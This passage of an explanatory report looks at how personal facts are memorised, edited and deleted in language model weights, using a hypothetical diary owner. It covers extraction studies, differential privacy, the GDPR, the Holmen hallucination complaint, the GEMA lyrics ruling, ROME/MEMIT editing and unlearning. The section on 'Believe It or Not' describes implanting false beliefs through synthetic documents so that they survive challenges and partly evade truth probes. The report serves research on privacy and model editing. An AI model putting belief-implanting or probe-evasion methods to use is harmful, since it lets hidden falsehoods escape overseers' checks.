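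About 77 per cent of that coverage came from runs of five to nine words. Only 5.6 per cent came from runs of 50 or more words, which made up roughly 3 per cent of the average book. Some short matches could be common phrases, but the researchers' control tests indicated that chance would produce much less coverage than they found. The evidence is much stronger for a few famous books. GPT-4o reproduced 69 per cent of *Coraline*, a children's novel by Neil Gaiman, in runs of at least 50 words.

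The text must have come from pre-training, because the Murakami novels don't contain it. Liu and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 405B at different stages of training. The original model readily reproduced books, the version trained to follow instructions hardly did, and fine-tuning that version on Murakami brought most of the text back. Instruction training had made the model less likely to recite the books but had not removed them from the weights.

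Training on Virginia Woolf's novels had the same effect as training on Murakami's, while training on machine-written stories had very little. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to pre-training, which almost certainly included Woolf but not the stories. But the stories were also simple, and may have differed from literary prose in other ways that matter. The comparison used only one test book, *The Handmaid's Tale*.

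Liu and colleagues cite two studies that found a similar revival after fine-tuning on personal data rather than novels. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) examined email addresses, including those in the Enron collection. Some addresses that nobody could extract from a model at one stage of training became extractable later. Adding more personal data increased the risk that existing data could be extracted, and removing some addresses and retraining could expose others. A company that fine-tunes a model on Ana's diary should therefore test for leaks of other people's data too, including data it never supplied.

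### Differential privacy

A developer can limit in advance how much any single record affects a model. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(result from D′ is in S) + δ

The probabilities cover the randomness in training and, when the result is an answer, in choosing words. A small ε means the model behaves almost as if it had been trained without the record. The term δ is a small allowance for failure, such as one in 100,000.

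The usual method modifies gradient descent. At each step, it calculates a separate gradient for each record, shrinks any that exceed a fixed length, adds them up, and then adds random noise scaled to that length. The limit keeps any one record from changing the weights much, and the noise hides the change it does make. With many thousands of records, the changes they have in common add up and stand out above the noise, but a diary has far fewer records.

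Suppose each diary entry is a record and ε = 1, so that e^ε is about 2.7. A model trained without the ferry entry might answer "Split" 2 per cent of the time when asked where Ana was heading, because Split is a busy port. A model trained with the entry could then give that answer at most 5.4 per cent of the time, plus δ. This limit follows from the definition of differential privacy, so it holds for any prompt or adapter. Allowing the right answer 90 per cent of the time would require an ε of at least 3.8, the natural logarithm of 90/2.

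A model has a one in ten billion chance of guessing a random ten-digit phone number. ε would have to be about 23 for the guarantee to permit 90 per cent recall of that number. Research on language models commonly uses values as high as 8. At ε = 8, the guarantee still protects a random phone number that appears once, but it does not usefully limit what the model can reveal about whether Ana was going to Split. The actual leakage may be lower than the limit.

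The guarantee also weakens with repetition. If a fact appears in ten entries, the effective ε for that fact is ten times as large. At ε = 1 per entry, the bound grows from e to e^10, or about 22,000. Per-entry privacy could therefore let a model learn a semantic memory that Ana mentions often, such as being a vegetarian, while hiding a single episode, such as the day she missed the ferry.

To protect Ana herself, the developer must treat her whole diary as one record. A model trained this way on thousands of people can still learn what they have in common. But with a small ε, an adapter trained on Ana alone would behave much as if it had never been trained on the diary, which defeats its purpose. Du describes the same tension in agent memory generally, where storing everything looks useful but makes it harder to respect privacy and deletion requests.

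Differential privacy is better suited to components that users share. RPMem's memory networks and the shared adapter in Li's Engram system were trained on other people's histories, and a developer could train those parts with differential privacy. Ana's own adapter would still contain information about her, so the developer would have to protect it as carefully as the diary, with encryption and strict limits on who can query it.

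### Other people in the diary

Access controls of that kind protect Ana from strangers, but her diary also describes people who never agreed to have their information used for training. It mentions her sister's penicillin allergy, and her messages contain what her friends wrote to her. The same is true of the Enron emails, which come from the mailboxes of about 150 employees but also contain messages from people who wrote to them.

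Ana's consent doesn't cover her sister's data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) exempts purely personal or household activities, which would probably cover Ana if she trains an adapter at home for her own use. A company that trains one for her as a service isn't exempt and would need a legal basis for using the sister's data. Stricter rules apply to health data, such as an allergy.

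Removing names from the diary would help only a little, because "my sister" still identifies someone to anyone who knows Ana. Replacing the people would damage the memory, since much of what Ana wants to remember involves them. Differential privacy for each entry could hide a stranger mentioned in one entry, but not a sister who appears in many.

### Do weights contain personal data?

If weights contain personal data, storing or copying a model is subject to the GDPR, and people may have rights over the model itself. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that weights do not contain personal data. It reasoned that a language model stores fragments of words and mathematical relations between them, with no record of any individual. Rights of access, correction and erasure would then apply to the system's inputs and outputs, but not to the model. The authority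 also argued that unlawful training would not by itself make later use of the model unlawful.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different view in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. It held that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that authorities must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract training data about a person from it, or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. The assessment must cover all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

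Under this approach, measurements of leakage become legal evidence. Wang and Li's near-zero rate would help a developer, but an authority could ask why Wang and Li tried only prompts without any content. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a model should be tested again after fine-tuning if outsiders can fine-tune it.

A personal adapter is an easier case than a general model. The Board considers that models designed to provide data about the people they were trained on inevitably contain personal data, and gives the example of a model fine-tuned on someone's voice recordings to imitate the voice. Ana's adapter fits that description closely. Hamburg's argument also looks weak here, since the fragments in her adapter exist to reproduce facts about her on request. However, neither document binds a court.

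The rules may change. noyb, a campaigning organisation, opposes a leaked proposal by Ireland, which holds the presidency of the Council of the EU. noyb's *AI* (2026) describes the proposal as putting AI companies' profits above people's fundamental rights.

### Accuracy, erasure and the Holmen complaint

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate (Article 5) and gives people a right to have false data corrected (Article 16). In some circumstances they can also have data erased (Article 17), for example when a company no longer needs it or used it unlawfully. These rules suit a database, where someone can find the record, but a language model's hallucination about a person may not come from any record.

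When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, it said he had been sentenced to 21 years in prison for murdering two of his children and trying to murder the third. None of this had happened. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) reports that the story also included the correct number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. It is unclear whether those details came from training data, but they made the false claims more believable. In the same way, true details from Ana's diary would make an invented quarrel with her sister more believable.

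noyb is a privacy organisation based in Vienna. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) went to the Norwegian authority in March 2025 and accuses OpenAI of violating the principle of accuracy. The group wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model so that it stops producing such results, and suggests a fine. It argues that a notice telling users that ChatGPT can make mistakes doesn't satisfy the law.

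The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports OpenAI's reply that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that had since been given online search, which OpenAI said improves accuracy. noyb accepts that ChatGPT no longer tells this story about Holmen, but objects that the false information may still be in the model. In an earlier case about a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI had told noyb that it could block the data on certain prompts but could not correct it.

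The two sides disagree about what needs correcting. Search adds a good source to the prompt but leaves the weights unchanged, so the old answer could return whenever search is off or finds nothing. But the weights may never have stored a statement that Holmen killed anyone. The model may have combined a Norwegian name with a familiar kind of crime report while generating the answer. In that case, fine-tuning could make the answer less likely, but there would be no false record to erase. The complaint doesn't depend on which explanation is right, because even on Hamburg's view the law covers what a chatbot outputs about a person.

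Ireland's data protection authority had taken over as lead authority by June 2025. In November 2026, 20 months after the complaint, noyb still listed it as pending.

A separate case shows how little a person may be able to find out about their data in a training set. In June 2023, a complainant in the Netherlands asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data used in training. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025), OpenAI replied that its training data is not organised by person and has no index like a search engine's. It said it could search for a specific identifier, such as a verified email address, but this would not find every mention of someone. It found no instance of the complainant's email address, and promised to filter their verified data out of future training runs and not to train on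 content from their account.

The Irish authority closed the case after the complainant stopped responding, so it never ruled on whether the existing weights contained the person's data. A promise about future training does not change those weights. A company that trains personal adapters would find it harder to give the same answer, because it knows whose diary went into each adapter and can search that diary for the sister's name.

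### Song lyrics in the weights

The clearest court rulings on memory in weights come from copyright law. GEMA, a German organisation that collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, sued OpenAI over nine German songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". In November 2025 it won most of its case before the Munich regional court (LG München I).

The training data of GPT-4 and GPT-4o included the lyrics. GEMA's lawyers turned online search off and asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the words of a song were. They had told some of the chatbots to act as experts who knew all song lyrics. Such an instruction can make a model more likely to recite lyrics, but it doesn't contain them, so the match with the originals had to come from the weights.

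LG München I's published judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), treats memorised lyrics as copies. According to its headnotes, a work is physically fixed in a model if someone can make it perceptible again through a prompt, even if it is spread over the parameters and nobody can point to a separate record of it. According to Liu and colleagues, OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models do not store copies of what they learn from.

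OpenAI could not rely on the German exception for text and data mining, which lets companies copy works to analyse them. The court accepted that the exception covers copies made while assembling training data, but not copies that training leaves in the model. It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, because the users' questions were too simple to have provoked them. It ordered the company to stop, to disclose its use of the lyrics and the income from it, and to pay damages, with the amount still to be determined.

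Some of the lyrics came out altered, which GEMA argued also violated the songwriters' personal rights. The court did not consider the changes serious enough, according to the law firm MME (2026). A garbled text can therefore count as a copy of the original under copyright law even where the changes themselves have no legal consequence.

The ruling is about whether a model reproduces a protected work under copyright law. It doesn't decide whether weights contain personal data, which under data protection law means information about an identifiable person. But the court rejected the idea that information is absent from a model just because it is scattered over many numbers, and Hamburg's argument relies on a similar idea.

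OpenAI appealed in December 2025. *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a tracker from the law firm Hogan Lovells, listed the case as pending before Munich's higher regional court in May 2026, and it apparently still is. Meanwhile, the regional court whose ruling OpenAI appealed has ruled for GEMA against the music generator Suno. Its order of 31 July also forbids Suno to copy the songs in the United States for training (LG München I, 2026). The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which keeps a recognisable version of a work without keeping every detail.

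A British court had reached the opposite conclusion in November 2025, in the photo agency Getty Images' case against the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. It held that the model's weights do not store the pictures and are not a copy of them. The EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to settle the question for member states. The Munich judges chose not to refer the OpenAI case to it, partly because, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes, a Hungarian case raising similar questions was already before that court.

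## Correcting and deleting what the weights hold

Suppose a model trained on Ana's diary has learned that her doctor is Dr Vidal, and Ana then switches to Dr Soler. In a text store, correcting this would mean changing one line, but training the weights on the new sentence might also change the model's answer about who her dentist is. The correction works if the model uses the new name wherever it matters. Ana may later want the fact that Dr Vidal was her doctor deleted from the model entirely, and the right to erasure may give her the right to demand this. The deletion works only if no question can get the model to reveal that fact.

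### Locating a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched for where a model retrieves a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, three times on each of 1,000 statements, such as one placing the Space Needle in Seattle. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal state from the first run. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward blocks, so they concluded that these blocks retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

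Their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), treats one matrix W in such a block as a store of keys and values, like the simplified memory that Kaplan and colleagues used. For a subject's key k, the block adds the value Wk to the model's internal state. Changing Ana's doctor takes three steps:

1. The program runs the model on about 50 short random texts that end in "Ana" and averages the inputs to W at the last token. This average is the key, k\*.
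2. It searches for an output v\* that makes the model continue "Ana's doctor is" with "Dr Soler". A penalty keeps the continuation of "Ana is a" close to what it was. No weights change yet.
3. It changes W so that k\* produces exactly v\*, while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

The third step has a direct solution:

W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

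C is the sum of the products kkᵀ for keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, so it records which directions the model uses often. Multiplying k\* by C⁻¹ makes the edit smaller in those directions. In the earlier example, Milan's key was (1, 0) and Bergadena's was (0.8, 0.6), and a gradient step on Bergadena moved Milan's scores by 80 per cent as much as Bergadena's. Suppose C contains Milan's key 100 times and the key (0, 1) once. Then C⁻¹k\* is (0.008, 0.6), and the edit moves Milan's scores by only about 2 per cent as much as Bergadena's.

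This protection depends on the sample. Wikipedia mentions Milan often but doesn't mention Ana's sister, so an edit to Ana could still alter what the model has stored about her sister. A developer editing personal facts should probably add keys from the rest of the diary to C.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements. After a single edit, GPT-2 XL assigned the new answer a higher probability than the old one in every case, and in 96.4 per cent of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, that answer had the higher probability 75.4 per cent of the time, down from 78.1 per cent before the edit. With plain fine-tuning instead of ROME, it fell to 40.4 per cent.

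Even a successful edit can produce hallucinated recall. When the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. They warn that an edited model generates plausible new claims without basis. A model that has learned about Dr Soler might similarly invent a reason why Ana changed doctors. ROME also edits a fact in one direction only, so the prompt "Dr Vidal's patients include" could still produce Ana's name.

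A second method, MEMIT, writes many facts at once. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, calculate the change as

Δ = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

K holds the keys of all the new facts, and R holds the gaps between the values they should produce and those they produce now. C₀ is C multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly to protect old facts. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main difference between the methods is that ROME requires each new value exactly, whereas MEMIT accepts a small error on both new and old facts. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, MEMIT scored 96.7 per cent on the new facts. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored 21.0 per cent and destroyed nearly everything else.

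### Answers to ordinary questions

These scores come from lenient tests. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, edited models to correct questions they had answered wrongly, then scored the same edits in the usual way and as an ordinary question-answering test would. These are the results for Llama 2 7B, with one edit at a time:

| Method | Usual test | Realistic test |
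|---|---|---|
| FT-M (fine-tuning) | 100% | 61.1% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% |
| MEND (a network that predicts the weight change) | 94.2% | 33.3% |
| WISE (a side memory) | 99.8% | 21.6% |
| GRACE (a side memory) | 98.3% | 1.2% |

If the correct answer is "Dr Marta Soler", the usual test supplies "Dr Marta" and checks whether the model predicts "Soler", even if the model would have given a different first name. This is called teacher forcing. The test also cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one, so a model that would continue "or possibly Dr Vidal" is not penalized. Yang and colleagues found that these two practices inflated scores the most. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) also gives teacher forcing as one reason why edited models do well in tests but much worse when they have to generate text from their own previous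 output.

Average scores on two older benchmarks also fell, from about 96 per cent to 44 and 56 per cent, so the questions were not the main problem.

### Facts that depend on the edited one

If Ana has a new doctor, her doctor's address has changed too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call such consequences ripple effects and built a benchmark, RippleEdits, to measure them. *SUIT* (2025) used it to test 100 edits with MEMIT and with AlphaEdit, a later method that confines each change to directions that the protected keys don't use. The examples here apply the six kinds of question to Ana:

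| Kind of question | Example | AlphaEdit | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Who is one of Dr Soler's patients? | 21.0% | 18.8% |
| A fact about the new answer | Where does Ana's doctor work? | 48.2% | 25.6% |
| Reaching the subject indirectly | Who is the doctor of the diary's author? | 0% | 0% |
| Another name for the subject | Who is Anica's doctor? (a nickname) | 100% | 13.1% |
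| Other answers that remain true | Which other doctors does Ana see? | 100% | 7.4% |
| Unrelated facts about the subject | Where was Ana born? | 59.7% | 22.0% |

MEMIT did much better with alternative names in Cohen and colleagues' own experiments, where every method scored at least 86.8 per cent on them. They counted only successful edits, which may explain part of the difference. The zeros in the third row are probably because an edit takes effect at the subject's name, which "the diary's author" doesn't contain. *MQuAKE* (2023) tests the same weakness with questions such as who the British Prime Minister is married to, after an edit has changed who the Prime Minister is.

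Cohen and colleagues also examined the wrong answers LLaMA gave after ROME edits. Only about a fifth were the model's old answer, 45 per cent were non-answers such as "unknown", and the rest were other wrong answers. So the edits often disturbed related facts without updating them.

In their tests, putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than editing the weights, and it still does. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, tested 100 edits from RippleEdits on Qwen2.5-7B. The model scored 43.8 per cent with retrieval, 16.8 with AlphaEdit, 14.5 with ROME and 15.2 with no edit.

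### Many corrections in a row

Ana will need to make more than one correction over time. In 2024, *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* reported that successive ROME and MEMIT edits gradually affected other facts and then disabled the model. In Singh's tests, ROME lost all its earlier edits within 25 steps. Yang and colleagues found an average success rate of about 10 per cent after 1,000 edits.

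Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, trace the damage to the way changes accumulate. MEMIT protects facts from pre-training, but it doesn't protect earlier edits, and each new change starts from weights that the previous ones have already shifted. In the worst case, the weights grow in proportion to the number of edits. If the method also protects earlier edits, as AlphaEdit does, the worst case grows only with the logarithm of that number, though both methods still failed after about 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. Liu and colleagues instead keep two running sums over all the edits so far:

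A = λ₁Σkᵢkᵢᵀ + λ₂K₀K₀ᵀ and B = λ₁Σrᵢkᵢᵀ

W = W₀ + BA⁻¹

W₀ is the original matrix, K₀ holds the keys to protect, rᵢ is the gap between the value wanted for edit i and the original output, and the two λs balance new facts against old ones. The result is the same as if the program had made all the edits at once, at least when it treats each layer separately. After 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B, the model still gave 91.3 per cent of the new CounterFact answers, and its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had fallen only from 72.5 after the first 1,000 edits to 70.5.

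However, only 8.8 per cent of the answers that should have stayed the same did, and the figure was already 11.3 per cent after 1,000 edits. A model can therefore pass general tests even after edits have changed many of its other answers. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) protect the strongest directions in each weight matrix, which repeated edits tend to disrupt, and report better results with up to 20,000 edits. *EtCon* (2025) follows each edit with reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. It averaged 56.8 on Yang and colleagues' questions with Qwen2.5-7B, 35.7 points above the next best method, but across its tests it preserved only a quarter to a third of unrelated answers.

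Editing models that reason before answering brings further problems. *CRANE* (2026) reports that, in models that also take images, editing can destroy the format of their reasoning. Such models also tend to reason about the contradiction between a new fact and the rest of what they have learned.

### Training on documents about the new fact

A developer can instead describe the change in many texts and train on those. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) found that introducing new facts through stories helped with every dataset and method tested. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used far more text to test how deeply a model takes in an implanted fact. Most of their facts were false, such as the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the normal temperature is 350°F).

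For each fact, the researchers wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. A language model turned this into 40,000 varied documents, including news articles and textbooks, and they added a marker to the start of each one. They then mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained an adapter for Llama 3.3 70B on the combined set. Without the markers and web pages, the model tended to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.

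They compared this with AlphaEdit and with the most persuasive of 20 prompts. To see whether the model used the cake fact, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Both the documents and the prompt usually made the model rely on the implanted fact, while AlphaEdit did poorly. The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because it takes a single short statement, so the researchers had to break each description into many edits.

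Under pressure, the prompted model often abandoned the fact. The model trained on documents mostly kept to it, even when told that its training had included something false and when challenged by another model over four rounds of argument. Longer reasoning made almost no difference. Training on documents worked less well for facts that contradict basic science. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text about it.

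Slocum and colleagues also used truth probes like those in the Darwin experiments. A standard probe classified most of the facts implanted through document training as true and the facts they replaced as false. A stricter probe, trained on both implanted and genuine facts, could still identify most of the implanted ones, but it failed on the most plausible, such as invented news from after the model's training data ended. The researchers caution that a probe may detect some oddity of synthetic text, so a detectable difference doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the implanted facts.

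A change of doctor is plausible, so this method would probably suit it. Documents can also cover what a one-line edit misses, including the new address, the date of the change and sentences that start with Dr Soler. But 40,000 documents of 500 tokens each would take 20 million tokens to change one name. A private fact that contradicts little else might need far fewer. The tests also measure only which answer the model favours, so a model that has fully adopted the new fact might still produce "Dr Vidal" when someone asks who Ana's previous doctor was.

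### What counts as deletion

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) defines exact unlearning as producing the same distribution of models as retraining from scratch without the data. The definition refers to a distribution because training involves chance, so two retrainings would also differ. Approximate unlearning allows a limited difference. Its formal version sets the limit with ε and δ, as differential privacy does, but compares the unlearned model with a retrained one. Most methods for language models have no proven ε. Researchers adjust the weights until the model performs well on tests, so these methods aim for approximate unlearning but don't guarantee it.

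Unlearning should lower the probability of a deleted fact to what it would be in a model retrained without the diary. Such a model might still produce "Dr Vidal" 1 per cent of the time because the surname is fairly common, so the probability should fall from 90 per cent to about 1 per cent. If it falls to one in a billion, someone comparing the name with other surnames could infer that it was the one removed.

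TOFU, a benchmark that Maini and colleagues published in 2024, allows this comparison. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) describes how researchers fine-tune a model on questions and answers about fictitious authors, then have it unlearn some of those authors. They compare the result with a model that never trained on the unlearned authors. Pre-training can't have supplied the answers because the authors are invented.

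### Losses for forgetting

Suppose one of the fictitious authors is a novelist whose father was a baker. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training. It raises the loss on the answer y to the question x, which amounts to minimising

L_forget = log p(y | x)

This loss has no minimum, so it keeps falling as the probability of "baker" drops from 90 per cent to 1 per cent and then to one in a million. Training therefore continues to change the weights long after the model has stopped giving that answer. Because the model uses the same weights to answer similar questions about the other authors' fathers, it can end up unable to answer those questions or even to write properly.

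Negative preference optimization, or NPO, slows down as it succeeds:

L_forget = (2/β) log[1 + (p(y | x)/p₀(y | x))^β]

Here p₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the model before unlearning. The gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by 2ρ^β/(1 + ρ^β), where ρ = p/p₀. With β = 1, this factor is 1 at the start and 0.18 once the probability has dropped to a tenth of p₀. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) notes that the frozen copy becomes a poor reference after many passes, which led other researchers to develop versions without one.

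Neither loss contains anything about the remaining authors, so developers usually add a second term:

L = L_forget + λL_retain

L_retain can be the ordinary loss on questions about the other authors or, as in self-distillation, a measure of how much the model's answers to them differ from the original model's. Raising λ protects these answers better but makes the baker more likely to remain in the weights. For Ana, the retained examples should include the facts closest to the deleted one, such as her dentist's name. They must leave out any entry that mentions Dr Vidal, since training on it would teach the model the name again.

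A developer could also train the model to answer "I was never told who Ana's doctor is". The other losses make "Dr Vidal" unlikely, which makes some other name more likely, so the model may invent a doctor. Training the model to say it was never told solves this problem, but it may give that answer only to questions like those in the training data, and the old association may remain in the weights.

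### Removed or only suppressed

*LLM Ghostbusters* describes this outcome for cautious methods that mostly alter the model's output. The model stops reproducing the text word for word but still leaks the information in paraphrase, sometimes as new hallucinations. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), studies have consistently recovered supposedly forgotten information by rewording questions, translating them or adding prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions.

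Further training can also bring the information back, even when the new data looks harmless. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* identifies syntax as a hidden cause of this relearning, which would fit Dang and colleagues' finding that the effects of fine-tuning spread through similar wording. Similarly, training on Murakami's novels revived passages from other books, although instruction training, rather than unlearning, had suppressed them.

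If deleted information returns after further training, this proves the weights still held it only if the new data couldn't have supplied it. To test for Dr Vidal, a developer could train the unlearned model on entries about Ana's holidays, and give the same training to a model that never saw the doctor's name. If only the first model then starts to produce "Dr Vidal", its weights had kept something. The developer should also compare the two models' probabilities for the name in both directions, with reworded and translated questions. Passing all these tests wouldn't prove deletion, because another prompt or training set might recover the name. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* names verification as a key challenge.

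### Systems built for deletion

Designers can avoid much of this difficulty by deciding in advance where each fact will go. If the diary was used to train only Ana's own adapter, the developer can remove just Dr Vidal by deleting the name from the training text and training a new adapter on the untouched base model. Deng's personal adapters took at most ten minutes each to train, so exact unlearning is practical at that scale. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) calls even partial retraining prohibitively expensive, but it refers to models with billions of parameters.

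A merged adapter is harder to remove. Subtracting BA works if the developer kept the file and the weights haven't changed since the merge. If someone has trained the merged model further, the later updates started from weights that contained the diary, and subtracting BA doesn't undo the diary's influence on those updates. It also doesn't remove what another model learned by training on the adapter's answers.

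The SISA method applies the same idea to a larger dataset. It splits the data into parts, trains a separate sub-model on each and combines their answers. It also saves checkpoints during training, so retraining can restart from just before the deleted record was used. With ten parts, one deletion affects one sub-model. Ten random deletions would affect between six and seven on average, and deleting every mention of a sister who appears throughout the diary could affect all ten. Both surveys cited here treat this kind of method as too resource-intensive for large language models. Splitting the data between adapters, as in Pan and colleagues' system with one adapter per event, would take fewer resources, but information about a doctor mentioned in five events would be in five adapters.

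Storing each fact in its own row allows finer deletion. In Singh's system, INLAY, the model stays frozen and the rows sit in an outside table, each with an embedding as its key and the answer's tokens as its content. When a question matches a row, the program raises the scores of that row's tokens. When no row matches, the output is identical to the original model's. Writing a row takes 5 to 15 milliseconds, and deleting it removes the fact exactly. But if the weights already contain Dr Vidal, a row with Dr Soler only overrides the old name, and deleting that row would expose it again.

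Li's Engram tables should also allow clean removal, because restoring the original rows restores the original model. Removing a single fact is less clean for users with more than about 30 facts, because Li optimises all their rows together so that the facts don't interfere. The numbers stored for Ana's dentist may then depend slightly on Dr Vidal, and strict deletion would mean optimising the remaining facts again. Liu and colleagues' running sums could similarly allow edits to ordinary weights to be removed, because subtracting a fact's terms from A and B gives the matrix the model would have had without that edit. The developer would need to have kept the key and the gap for each edit, which are themselves traces of the fact. The method also can't remove anything the model learned in ordinary training.

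After deleting a fact, a system should go back to saying that it was never told. Standard editing benchmarks can't test this. Singh tried every available action on 1,689 of their questions, and abstaining was never the only correct one, because every question was about a stored fact. When Singh withheld the relevant fact for half of the questions, abstaining was sometimes the best action.

Facts are easiest to delete when they are kept outside the weights, but a text memory also copies them. Du describes systems that summarise each turn, session and topic, and others that spread records over several stores. Dr Vidal's name could survive in a topic summary after someone deletes the original message.

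| Where the fact is | How to remove it | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Retrain, or attempt approximate unlearning | Traces that rewording or further training may bring out |
| A separate adapter | Train a new one without the fact | Copies, merged versions, models trained on its answers |
| Sub-models trained on parts of the data | Retrain every part that contains the fact | Later checkpoints, and the same fact in a part nobody checked |
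| Addressable rows | Delete the row, or restore its original numbers | Rows for other wordings, rows optimised together with it, an older version in the weights |
| A text store | Delete the record | Summaries, embeddings, logs, backups |

Every design that trains on the diary can also leave training data behind. Methods that make a fact easy to recall first rewrite it many times, as paraphrases, questions and answers, or invented scenes. If any of this text survives, the next round of training will teach the model about Dr Vidal again. A search for his name would miss "the doctor who treated her knee", and a generated passage may combine several entries, only one of which Ana wants to delete. A developer can prepare by labelling each generated text with its source diary entries, then deleting or regenerating every text labelled with a removed entry.
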